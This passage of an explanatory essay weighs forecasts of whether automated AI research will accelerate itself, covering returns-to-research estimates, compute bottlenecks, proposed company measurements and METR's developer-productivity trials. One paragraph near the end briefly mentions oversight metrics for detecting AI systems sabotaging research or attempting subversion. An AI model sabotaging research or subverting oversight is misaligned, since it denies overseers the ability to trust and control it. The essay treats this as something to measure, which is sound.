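| Researchers' views on how much a cut in compute would slow them | 21 |
| Cobb-Douglas calculation | 15 |

The last row uses a labour exponent of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster thinker does not duplicate anyone's work. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easy improvements by then. The survey figures are uncertain, since the same five people gave answers almost three times as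 high when the question changed.

For r, they began with an estimate from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had already described the returns to research as crucial to the pace of AI development. They then made a series of adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
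| Efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the initial training | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments almost cancel out. Because most of them rest on judgement, Davidson and Houlden give r a log-uniform distribution from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6. Their estimate of an about 60 percent chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump follows from that choice, because 58 percent of the distribution lies above 1.

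They also estimate a ceiling on how efficient AI training can become. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28, which suggests that AI training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matches the brain. They then guess at how far the brain is from the best possible learner, given that it sees little data for its size and cannot copy what another brain has learned. In total, they allow for 6 to 16 further tenfold improvements. In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling.

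They ran many simulations with inputs drawn from these ranges. In about 60 percent of them, AI made more than three years of overall progress within one year, with three years being roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. In about 20 percent, it made more than ten years of progress within one year. The 60 percent figure is separate from the chance that r is above 1. The results hardly changed in a version where training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up.

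Most of this speed comes from the initial jump. With every input at its median value, their equations give a pace that starts at eight times the old one, peaks at about nine times within three months, and falls below three times by the end of the year. That adds up to a little over three years of overall progress. A lasting acceleration requires r well above their median, or a very distant ceiling. However, their equations hold compute constant, which understates the acceleration if companies keep buying chips, as they probably would.

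### Tenfold faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues do a simpler calculation. They take λ and β from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 31 percent, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, as at today's pace, nine doublings take

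4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This estimate is cautious in leaving out any initial jump from automation, but its λ of 1.40 is generous. That value means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although researchers who work in parallel usually duplicate some effort. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

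The treatment of compute matters more. With a labour exponent of 0.5, the exponent on A falls from 0.39 to −0.31 (0.5 × 1.40 − 1.01), and progress slows after automation instead of speeding up. Ho and Whitfill reach a similar conclusion with a labour exponent of about a third, which cuts the effective returns threefold, to below 1.

### The premises that carry the argument

This view depends on full automation because R grows in proportion to A only if AI does all the work. If people still have to do some of it, their limited time can hold back the rest. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and consider full automation possible in that time. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) expected a model to train its own successor within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with a weaker model. Patel goes further and expects AI to compress the progress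 from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, and to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Much of the disagreement is about dates. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil is more sceptical, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, but still puts the chance at around 20 percent.

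The returns to research, r, must also stay above 1 long enough to matter. Everyone who holds this view accepts that r will eventually fall, and two of the three 90 percent intervals behind Chan and colleagues' figures already include values below 1.

Finally, acceleration can last only if compute for experiments does not become the limit. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and they cite OpenAI's prediction of some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But if useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, this reduction does not help, because the same algorithms make those training runs more efficient too. Chan and colleagues concede that, in that case, the limited data suggest software alone could not produce an explosion.

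## The view that compute and unautomated tasks will limit acceleration

Some forecasters accept that AI labour will become plentiful but doubt that AI research will keep accelerating. In their view, research benchmarks measure this labour, but the pace of progress depends on inputs that stay scarce, mainly experimental compute and the parts of a researcher's job that AI can't do.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu developed much of this argument while writing for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Erdil and Matthew Barnett, quantifies it. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, made a related case in September 2026 using data from inside AI companies. These writers still expect AI to change a great deal. Erdil finds explosive economic growth quite plausible, because an economy that AI had broadly automated could also build far more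 chips. He doubts that AI researchers in a single data centre could produce similar growth by improving software alone.

### Ideas and experiments

In the Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett agree that if research needed nothing but thought, self-sustaining acceleration would be about as likely as not. But they argue that research also needs data, which researchers get by using compute to run experiments. If AI supplied unlimited ideas, a company would soon have more experiments than its chips could run. Getting more chips requires physical work, which AI could speed up only if it were widely used across the semiconductor industry and its suppliers.

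The two inputs already seem to be growing at very different rates. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures use by valuing the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. Doubling every month would mean about 4,000-fold growth in a year. Experimental compute grows three- to fourfold a year, according to the Epoch AI essay.

### The ceiling on research effort

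The CES function shows how much this imbalance could matter. Measure labour L and experimental compute E so that both equal 1 today, which makes research effort R equal 1 as well. If σ is below 1, the exponent ρ = (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, only the compute term is left:

R = γ^(1/ρ) · E = (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)) · E

With equal weights (γ = 0.5) and fixed compute, the ceiling is therefore 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's effort. For σ = 0.7, the exponent is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the ceiling is about 5 times today's effort. The table shows how quickly effort approaches the ceiling.

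| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |

At σ = 0.7, a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort almost to the ceiling on what labour alone can achieve, but at σ = 0.9, even a millionfold increase leaves effort far below the ceiling. Compute would then hardly stop an acceleration in its early stages. Because the ceiling is a hundred times as high at 0.9 as at 0.7, the argument depends on knowing σ fairly precisely.

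It also needs a value for γ, the percentage by which effort rises today when experimental compute rises by one percent. With σ still at 0.7, the ceiling is about 17 if γ is 0.3 and 2.3 if γ is 0.7, because a company that is already short of compute has less to gain from extra labour.

These ceilings apply to research effort, and progress speeds up by less because some of the work is duplicated. With λ at 0.75, five times the effort gives 3.3 times the rate of algorithmic progress.

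Ideas also keep getting harder to find while compute stays fixed. Suppose that effort jumps to its ceiling of 5, that λ and β are both 1, and that algorithmic efficiency was growing threefold a year. Progress is five times as fast at first. Once efficiency has grown fivefold, each further proportional gain is five times as hard, and progress slows to its old rate. This takes just under nine months, during which the company makes as much progress as it would have made in about a year and a half at the old rate. After that, progress is slower than it was before automation, unless the company gets more chips.

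In general, the pace returns to its original level after efficiency has grown 5^r-fold, which is less than tenfold if r is below about 1.4. This may be why the Epoch AI essay claims that with σ at 0.7 the feedback loop would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold, but the essay gives no calculation. Forethought's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tries to reconstruct one and gets a maximum speed of 6 instead of 5 because it rounds ρ from −0.43 to −0.4.

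If the supply of chips keeps growing, the ceiling on research effort rises in proportion. Unlimited AI labour would then give a company a one-time increase in research effort of up to fivefold, after which effort could grow only as fast as experimental compute.

### Where the figure of 0.7 comes from

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at how inputs combine in the rest of the economy. They cited a 2014 estimate by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. At that value, manufacturers raise the ratio of machinery to labour by about 7 percent when labour becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to machinery.

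The Epoch AI essay uses this figure as a baseline. It argues that complementary inputs are common, so anyone who thinks AI research is an exception should have a reason. Erdil and Barnett call their evidence low-quality and accept that σ could be 1 or more in AI research, but they treat self-sustaining acceleration from software alone as unlikely by default.

That is a reasonable starting point when direct evidence is missing, but it cannot support a ceiling as exact as 5. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. These correspond to σ between 0.45 and 0.87, and to ceilings between just under 2 and about 100. Factories also differ from AI companies in ways that could matter. For example, better algorithms let an AI company run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu have since estimated σ from data on AI companies, but their two specifications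 lead to opposite conclusions.

### Algorithms and compute have improved together

The historical argument for complementarity is that, among the kinds of software Erdil and Barnett consider, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest improvement in algorithms. Both have recently run at three- to fourfold a year. If good algorithms came from thought alone, there would be no particular reason for the two to go together. An earlier Epoch AI post on the estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho suggests that they are linked because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. Without new hardware, researchers might run out of such ideas.

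Compute probably matters, since algorithms improved as it grew, but this pattern is weak evidence about σ. Faster growth in compute would also bring faster progress under a Cobb-Douglas function, where σ is 1 and there is no ceiling. A lot of money and many researchers also entered AI over the same period, and any of these inputs could have driven the improvement in algorithms. Erdil and Barnett concede that they cannot tell from this pattern how strongly the inputs complement each other.

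Erdil argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that many algorithmic gains work only at large scale. If so, past rates of improvement are also a poor guide to what a company could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Scarce compute would limit acceleration even if AI could do everything a researcher does. Erdil also thinks forecasters underrate how hard that job is to automate, because real workplaces are messy in ways that benchmarks leave out. He therefore doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general. In April 2025, his median estimate for automating remote work was about 20 years.

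The Epoch AI essay uses an occupational survey's list of 14 tasks for medical scientists to show how much of a research job isn't reasoning. Erdil and Barnett judge that six of the tasks need only abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. The example applies only partly to AI research, because medical scientists handle tissue samples and toxic materials, while AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers.

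Past automation is better evidence. Programmers have had improving software libraries for decades and, more recently, AI coding tools, and laboratories have bought labour-saving equipment. Erdil and Barnett point out that none of this caused a surge in scientific progress. One explanation is that research tasks complement one another, so speeding up some leaves researchers waiting for the rest, as growth theory would predict. But each of those tools automated a small part of the work, so their history is weaker evidence of what would happen if AI did nearly all of it.

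Erdil also expects AI labour to be less plentiful than it looks, because computers' advantage over people shrinks as tasks get closer to what human brains do well. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research OpenAI's Deep Research agent did in 2025. If this pattern holds, the first AI systems that can do all of a researcher's work may be slow and expensive, and Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million researchers on OpenAI's chips would be too high.

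### Naam's case

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, each improvement in AI now leads to a further improvement a tenth to a fifth as large. The whole series of further improvements would then add only 11 to 25 percent to the original. Naam calls the calibration tentative, says he could be wrong, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

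Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use coding agents. In a follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam points out that OpenAI's use of tokens per researcher had grown 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher had grown only 1.6-fold. Each doubling of tokens therefore went with about 7 percent more experiments. A compute limit on experiments could explain this, but agents may also have spent many of those tokens on other work, and the experiments may have become larger or better chosen. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has many potential bottlenecks, but it also reports that many staff believe agents are meaningfully speeding up research.

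Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate how much research AI can do alone, since OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter tasks than coding benchmarks suggest. Figures that OpenAI released in November fit this claim. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). METR's 50% time horizon for the best recent models is about a working week, at least ten times longer than those research tasks. But the two tests use different tasks, and the help an agent needed may have taken a human only a few minutes, so the gap could be smaller.

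Naam also argues that keeping up the current pace takes more and more resources. Longer training and longer thinking both bring diminishing returns, and he cites a statement by Anthropic that more powerful AI has been key to *maintaining* its current rate of progress. The Jones equation allows for this, and AI labour may be supplying part of the growth in effort that a constant pace requires. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports a similar view from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it takes more research spending than the last. Rising costs alone cannot show whether acceleration will be limited, because ideas get harder to find in the accelerating case too.

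In October, Naam considered running millions of agents at once. He concluded that more agents help to solve many problems quickly, but that each increase in their number does less to help them solve *harder* problems, and may eventually not help at all. In the Jones equation, λ would be low for extra copies of the same model. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem with about 10,000 agents is some evidence against this, since the problem was very hard, but a single success does not show how well a hundred agents would have done.

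The weakest part of his case is now the claim that progress shows no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, found that the company's overall capability progress had become about twice as fast within a year. Smith quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

### What would count against the view

Large, sustained gains in algorithmic efficiency while experimental compute stayed flat would be strong evidence against this view. Erdil gives about a 10 percent chance to a testable version of this, in which algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months within the next decade, while the stock of compute grows no more than twofold. He describes his arguments as not very strong, and thinks that self-sustaining acceleration would be about as likely as not if they failed. Together these estimates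 imply that he gives the arguments roughly a 20 percent chance of failing. Patel later reported that Erdil gave around 20 percent on a similar question with a much nearer deadline, so Erdil may have become less sceptical.

Erdil's threshold is close to the limit the ceiling calculation allows. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, doubling compute raises the ceiling on effort from 5 to 10, so a tenfold speed-up would require unlimited labour and no duplicated work. If a company observed such a speed-up, σ would almost certainly have to be higher, or the weight on compute lower.

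A short burst of progress would be weaker evidence against the view, because the view allows for a jump when labour first becomes abundant. In the example with λ and β both equal to 1, the pace returned to normal after a fivefold gain in efficiency. Gains that went well beyond that on the same chips, without slowing down, would be much harder to reconcile with the view. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, would also check whether faster work still produces new model designs once the early optimisations run out, or only uses up the compute budget sooner.

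The acceleration at Anthropic does not meet this test. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute had not caused it, but the test concerns the compute researchers use for experiments. That compute was also growing, and Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to it.

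## The view that the key quantities must be measured first

Outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from compute and how much from AI labour, because Anthropic kept most of the relevant evidence out of METR's public report. Some economists argue that the wider dispute also lacks the data to show which camp is right, and that AI companies could measure most of what is missing. These economists use the same equations as the other two camps.

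Ho and Whitfill made this argument in 2025. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists including Whitfill, worked out which measurements would decide the question. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers an expert workshop held in July 2025. It sets out the assumptions behind the participants' disagreements and the evidence that could test them.

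### Weaknesses in the data and the equation

To estimate the returns to research, r, an analyst needs a history of research effort and a history of algorithmic efficiency. Ho and Whitfill find problems with both. Analysts can measure effort by counting papers on language models, but this misses useful work in other fields. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Counting one company's staff and compute misses what the company learns from academic research. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r. For algorithmic efficiency, analysts usually have only an average rate of improvement and must assume steady progress.

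Ho and Whitfill also doubt the Jones equation itself, and better data would not remove those doubts. Jones designed it for economies in which inputs grow by a few percent a year, but forecasters apply it to a workforce that might grow a thousandfold in a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that unlimited researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, although experiments take time to run. Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, has proposed a version in which the current state of algorithms limits how much extra effort can achieve at once, but that version is harder to estimate.

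### A condition with three factors

Cunningham and colleagues begin with the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A. In the notation of the Jones equation it is

(1 − β) + λ · u · v

Here v is the percentage by which capability rises when A rises by one percent, and u is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by one percent. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a total above 1. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides leaves λ · u · v > β, and dividing by β gives

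r · u · v > 1

A one percent gain in A raises capability by v percent, which raises research effort by u · v percent. That extra effort can support a further gain in A of r · u · v percent, so if r · u · v is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. In the simplest case of full automation, where research effort is proportional to A, u · v equals 1 and the condition reduces to the familiar r > 1.

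The formula assumes that a unit of research effort has the same effect on algorithms whether it comes from people, AI systems or experimental compute. This strong assumption lets economists use the history of human research to predict the results of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model contradicts it, because agents in that model quickly run out of improvements within their reach while humans do not.

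### Estimating elasticities from budgets

If algorithmic progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Nobody can observe research effort directly, but a company's accounts contain enough to estimate its growth:

growth of effort = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

Each S is an input's share of research spending, and each g is that input's growth rate. The inputs are human researchers (L), experimental compute (E) and inference compute (K), which runs AI workers.

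Spending shares can stand in for elasticities because a cost-conscious company adjusts its budget until the last dollar spent on each input produces the same amount of research. If the last dollar spent on chips produced more research than the last dollar spent on staff, the company would move money from staff to chips. Once the budget is balanced this way, one percent more of an input that takes two thirds of the budget raises research effort by two thirds of one percent.

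Ho and Whitfill applied this method to OpenAI for the years after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, with two thirds of research spending going to compute. On these estimates, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than algorithmic efficiency.

A company may misjudge what its inputs are worth, in which case its budget reflects only what its managers believe. The method also assumes that the company can buy as many chips as it wants at the going price. If suppliers ration chips, compute's share of spending will understate its value to research. The ratio of growth rates also understates r when progress is speeding up, because A has not yet caught up with the recent growth in effort.

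### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues then put rough numbers into the condition. They measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so u is approximately the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| r, returns to research | 1 | algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year |
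| u, extra research effort per ECI point | unknown | almost no evidence |
| v, response of ECI to algorithmic efficiency | 6.5 | slope of ECI scores against the logarithm of training compute |

The condition becomes 1 × u × 6.5 > 1, so u must be above 0.154, meaning each ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. The same result follows from doublings. A doubling of A adds about 4.5 ECI points, and with r at 1, research effort must also double to keep progress at the same rate, so those 4.5 points must double effort. (With exact compounding, this takes nearly 17 percent per point.) Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive.

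To see whether AI is near this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic staff reported. They spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, assuming that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. This works out to a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

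Proponents of this view call the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, since it is the staff's own assessment. Even an accurate figure would overstate u, because it describes labour uplift and labour is only one input to research. With a labour exponent of 0.5, a fourfold uplift doubles research effort, and the gain per point falls from 9 percent to about 4 percent.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If uplift rose from 1 to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last four would have added about 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to be rising, and observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. By November 2026, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12.

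The threshold also depends on r:

| r | Research effort needed per ECI point | Would 9 percent be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | no |
| 1 | 15% | no |
| 1.5 | 10% | no |
| 2.1 | 7% | yes |

The last row shows the result if A grew tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, while research effort tripled. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which reach 1.9, would also put the threshold slightly below 9 percent. The conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on a value of r that few people would claim is accurate to within a factor of two. In a July note on the paper published by METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

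### A second estimate of research effort per point

u can also be estimated from spending data, without relying on what staff say. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effective AI labour equals K · C^γ, where C is capability and γ describes how far better AI can substitute for more AI. By the budget argument, u then equals γ times inference compute's share of research spending.

Older research on the trade-off between training and inference suggests that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. One extra ECI point would then be worth as much as running 16 to 35 percent more AI workers. There are no public data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research. Under the formula, inference would need to take 51 percent of research spending for u to reach the 15 percent threshold if γ is 0.3, and even the entire budget would fall just short if γ is 0.15.

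The 9 percent estimate would require an inference share of 29 to 58 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the true share is probably still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments, although OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. If the share is low, either staff overstate their uplift or γ is higher than the older research suggests. That research combined two studies of different tasks and earlier models, so a higher γ is quite possible.

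### Whether better algorithms can replace compute

The best-measured factor is v, but its value of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Applying it to A assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that initial training became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the scale of leading models, but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale.

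In an extreme version of this pattern, capability would be proportional to T · min(A, T), where T is training compute. Better algorithms would help until A reached T, and then do nothing until the company got more chips. In that case v would fall to zero, however much research the company did.

Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected their training runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make good use of smaller runs, as some academic laboratories already do. We cannot tell from past data how successful the companies would be.

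The calibration also leaves out the revenue a company gains from better AI, which pays for more chips and data. Including these effects requires five more elasticities, and Cunningham and colleagues set them aside mainly for simplicity and because the larger economic loops will be slower. A product below 1 therefore means that software alone is not sustaining acceleration, but progress could still speed up if companies bought chips faster.

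### Narrow and broad capability

The condition requires only that AI get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this ability "narrow capability", and they call the ability to do economically valuable work in general "broad capability". Progress in narrow capability could accelerate without faster progress in broad capability, most plausibly because AI improves quickly at tasks that a program can check, such as optimisation, coding and parts of mathematics, while good training data for other work remain scarce.

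Suppose that three successive doublings of A take 4, 3 and 2.25 months, so algorithmic progress is accelerating. If those doublings add 4, 2 and 1 points of broad capability, the monthly gain falls from 1 point to 0.67 and then 0.44. Scores on research benchmarks would rise faster and faster while AI's usefulness in ordinary jobs improved more slowly. These numbers are invented, but no measurement rules out this pattern.

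Narrowness can also limit the loop to a temporary period of faster growth. For instance, if two processes each use half of the computation in a training run and AI can improve only one of them, making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98 times, and no improvement to that process can raise it beyond 2.

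Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. An AI system working only to raise benchmark scores might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning after release, and either advance could quickly improve its other abilities.

The distinction also complicates the calibration, because ECI is a single scale. If a company mainly improves its models' research skills, research effort will rise a lot while ECI barely moves, and u will look very high. The unreleased Anthropic model fits this pattern, since it had only a small lead on AECI but a large one on the company's test of research ability. When u is high for this reason, v could still be low, so companies need to measure both on the same models.

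### Data that companies could release

Cunningham and colleagues match each gap in the calibration with something that a company could measure and, they think, feasibly publish:

| Quantity | What outsiders have now | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of A | estimates that rely on uncertain compute figures since 2024 | training compute of recent models |
| Human researchers | total headcounts, growing two- to threefold a year | researchers and engineers counted separately, by seniority |
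| Experimental compute | one estimate that it took 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | spending by research area over time |
| Inference for research | nothing | spending by research area over time |
| Total research spending | compute spending for several companies, without a history | yearly totals and an index of input prices |
| AI's contribution to research | surveys and benchmarks | results of agents on real training problems |

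A second way to measure growth in effort is to subtract the growth in input prices from the growth in total spending. This requires a price index, and no standard index suits AI research, where compute prices fall quickly and wages do not.

### Proposed experiments

It is hard to tell from company records how far labour can replace experimental compute, because the two have usually grown together. Whitfill and Wu estimated this from changes in the relative price of labour and compute and got conflicting results. The cleanest test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill propose randomising compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI labour could replace some of the human labour to make the experiment less expensive.

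Their cheapest proposal is a survey. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. The answer for doubling both would give an estimate of λ, and the separate answers would show which input is scarcer. But a doubling is too small to reveal much about the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights and λ at 0.75, twice the researchers would speed up progress by 24 percent if σ were 0.5 and by 30 percent if σ were 1, a difference no manager could reliably detect. Asking about ten or a hundred times the researchers would separate the two cases, but managers have no experience with such teams.

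Ho and Whitfill suggest two other kinds of experiment. One would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, companies could make progress with small experiments. The other would measure how much past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms. If data contributed a lot, Ho and Whitfill would be less confident that software alone could produce an explosion. They do not expect experiments to settle the debate, partly because testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model.

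### Metrics for automated research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics and rate how easily companies could collect each and how sensitive the results would be. Eight of them bear directly on the speed of research:

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research benchmarks | high | low | tasks lack the vague goals of real research |
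| Trials of humans, AI systems and mixed teams | moderate | low to moderate | human participants differ between trials |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | moderate to high | low to moderate | does not show what caused the gain |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | high | low | answers are subjective |
| How researchers spend their time | moderate | low to moderate | time spent is a poor guide to output |
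| Number of researchers and spread of performance | moderate to high | moderate to high | hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| How a company divides its compute | moderate to high | high | companies classify work differently |
| Compute's share of research spending | high | moderate | also rises with larger training runs |

The least sensitive metrics are surveys and benchmark scores, which companies already publish. The division of compute would supply the inference figure that the calibration lacks, but it is the most sensitive of the eight metrics. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for such figures and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. In the meantime, outsiders can estimate headcounts and compute use from public sources.

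Several of the metrics are more informative together. If compute takes up a rising share of a company's spending, AI could be replacing researchers or training runs could be getting bigger, and data on how the company divides its compute would help distinguish the two. Headcount is especially easy to misread. AI can make human researchers more valuable until it can do the whole job, so a company may hire more of them as automation advances.

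The other six metrics mainly concern human oversight. They cover tests of whether a company would catch an AI system sabotaging its research, evaluations of misaligned behaviour, AI's part in major decisions, defects in AI-generated work, real attempts at subversion, and the actions AI systems may take without approval.

AI companies have begun to release some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. Outsiders will need ways to check such figures, because a company that fears regulation has a reason to understate how much of its research it has automated.

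Many of the metrics show automation only after it has happened, and they may give little warning of a change in speed. If AI did nearly all research tasks but people still had to choose the direction of research, most of the metrics would show almost complete automation while progress sped up only modestly. Automating that last task would barely change the metrics but could make progress much faster. The same problem affects u, because it describes the value of the latest gain in capability, and the value of the next gain may be very different.

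## Do higher benchmark scores make researchers more productive?

The largest gap in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is how much each gain in AI capability helps researchers. Benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to find, but they may not show whether people with higher-scoring tools get more done. In early 2025, METR tested how AI tools affected programmers, whose work overlaps with the engineering side of AI research, and found that the tools slowed them down.

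### The 2025 trial of open-source developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

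The effect of AI is the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

S was +19 percent, so tasks took longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists had predicted a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent. The developers thought they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it (1/0.80), but they worked 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

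Earlier studies had found that AI helped. Some measured output in lines of code or code changes, and reported gains of 14 to 51 percent. But AI can raise those counts by writing longer code, or by leading people to split one job into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the coin flip. Other studies timed people on artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, which probably resemble a lot of the models' training data.

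The developers knew their code very well, their projects had high standards, and only 44 percent of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still be useful in other settings. The models are also long out of date. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the times they recorded matters more today, because many later estimates of uplift come from asking people.

### The follow-up trial

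METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

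Both later intervals include zero, so they alone don't establish that AI helped. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, and by more than the raw data suggest, because the trial was missing the work AI helped with most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

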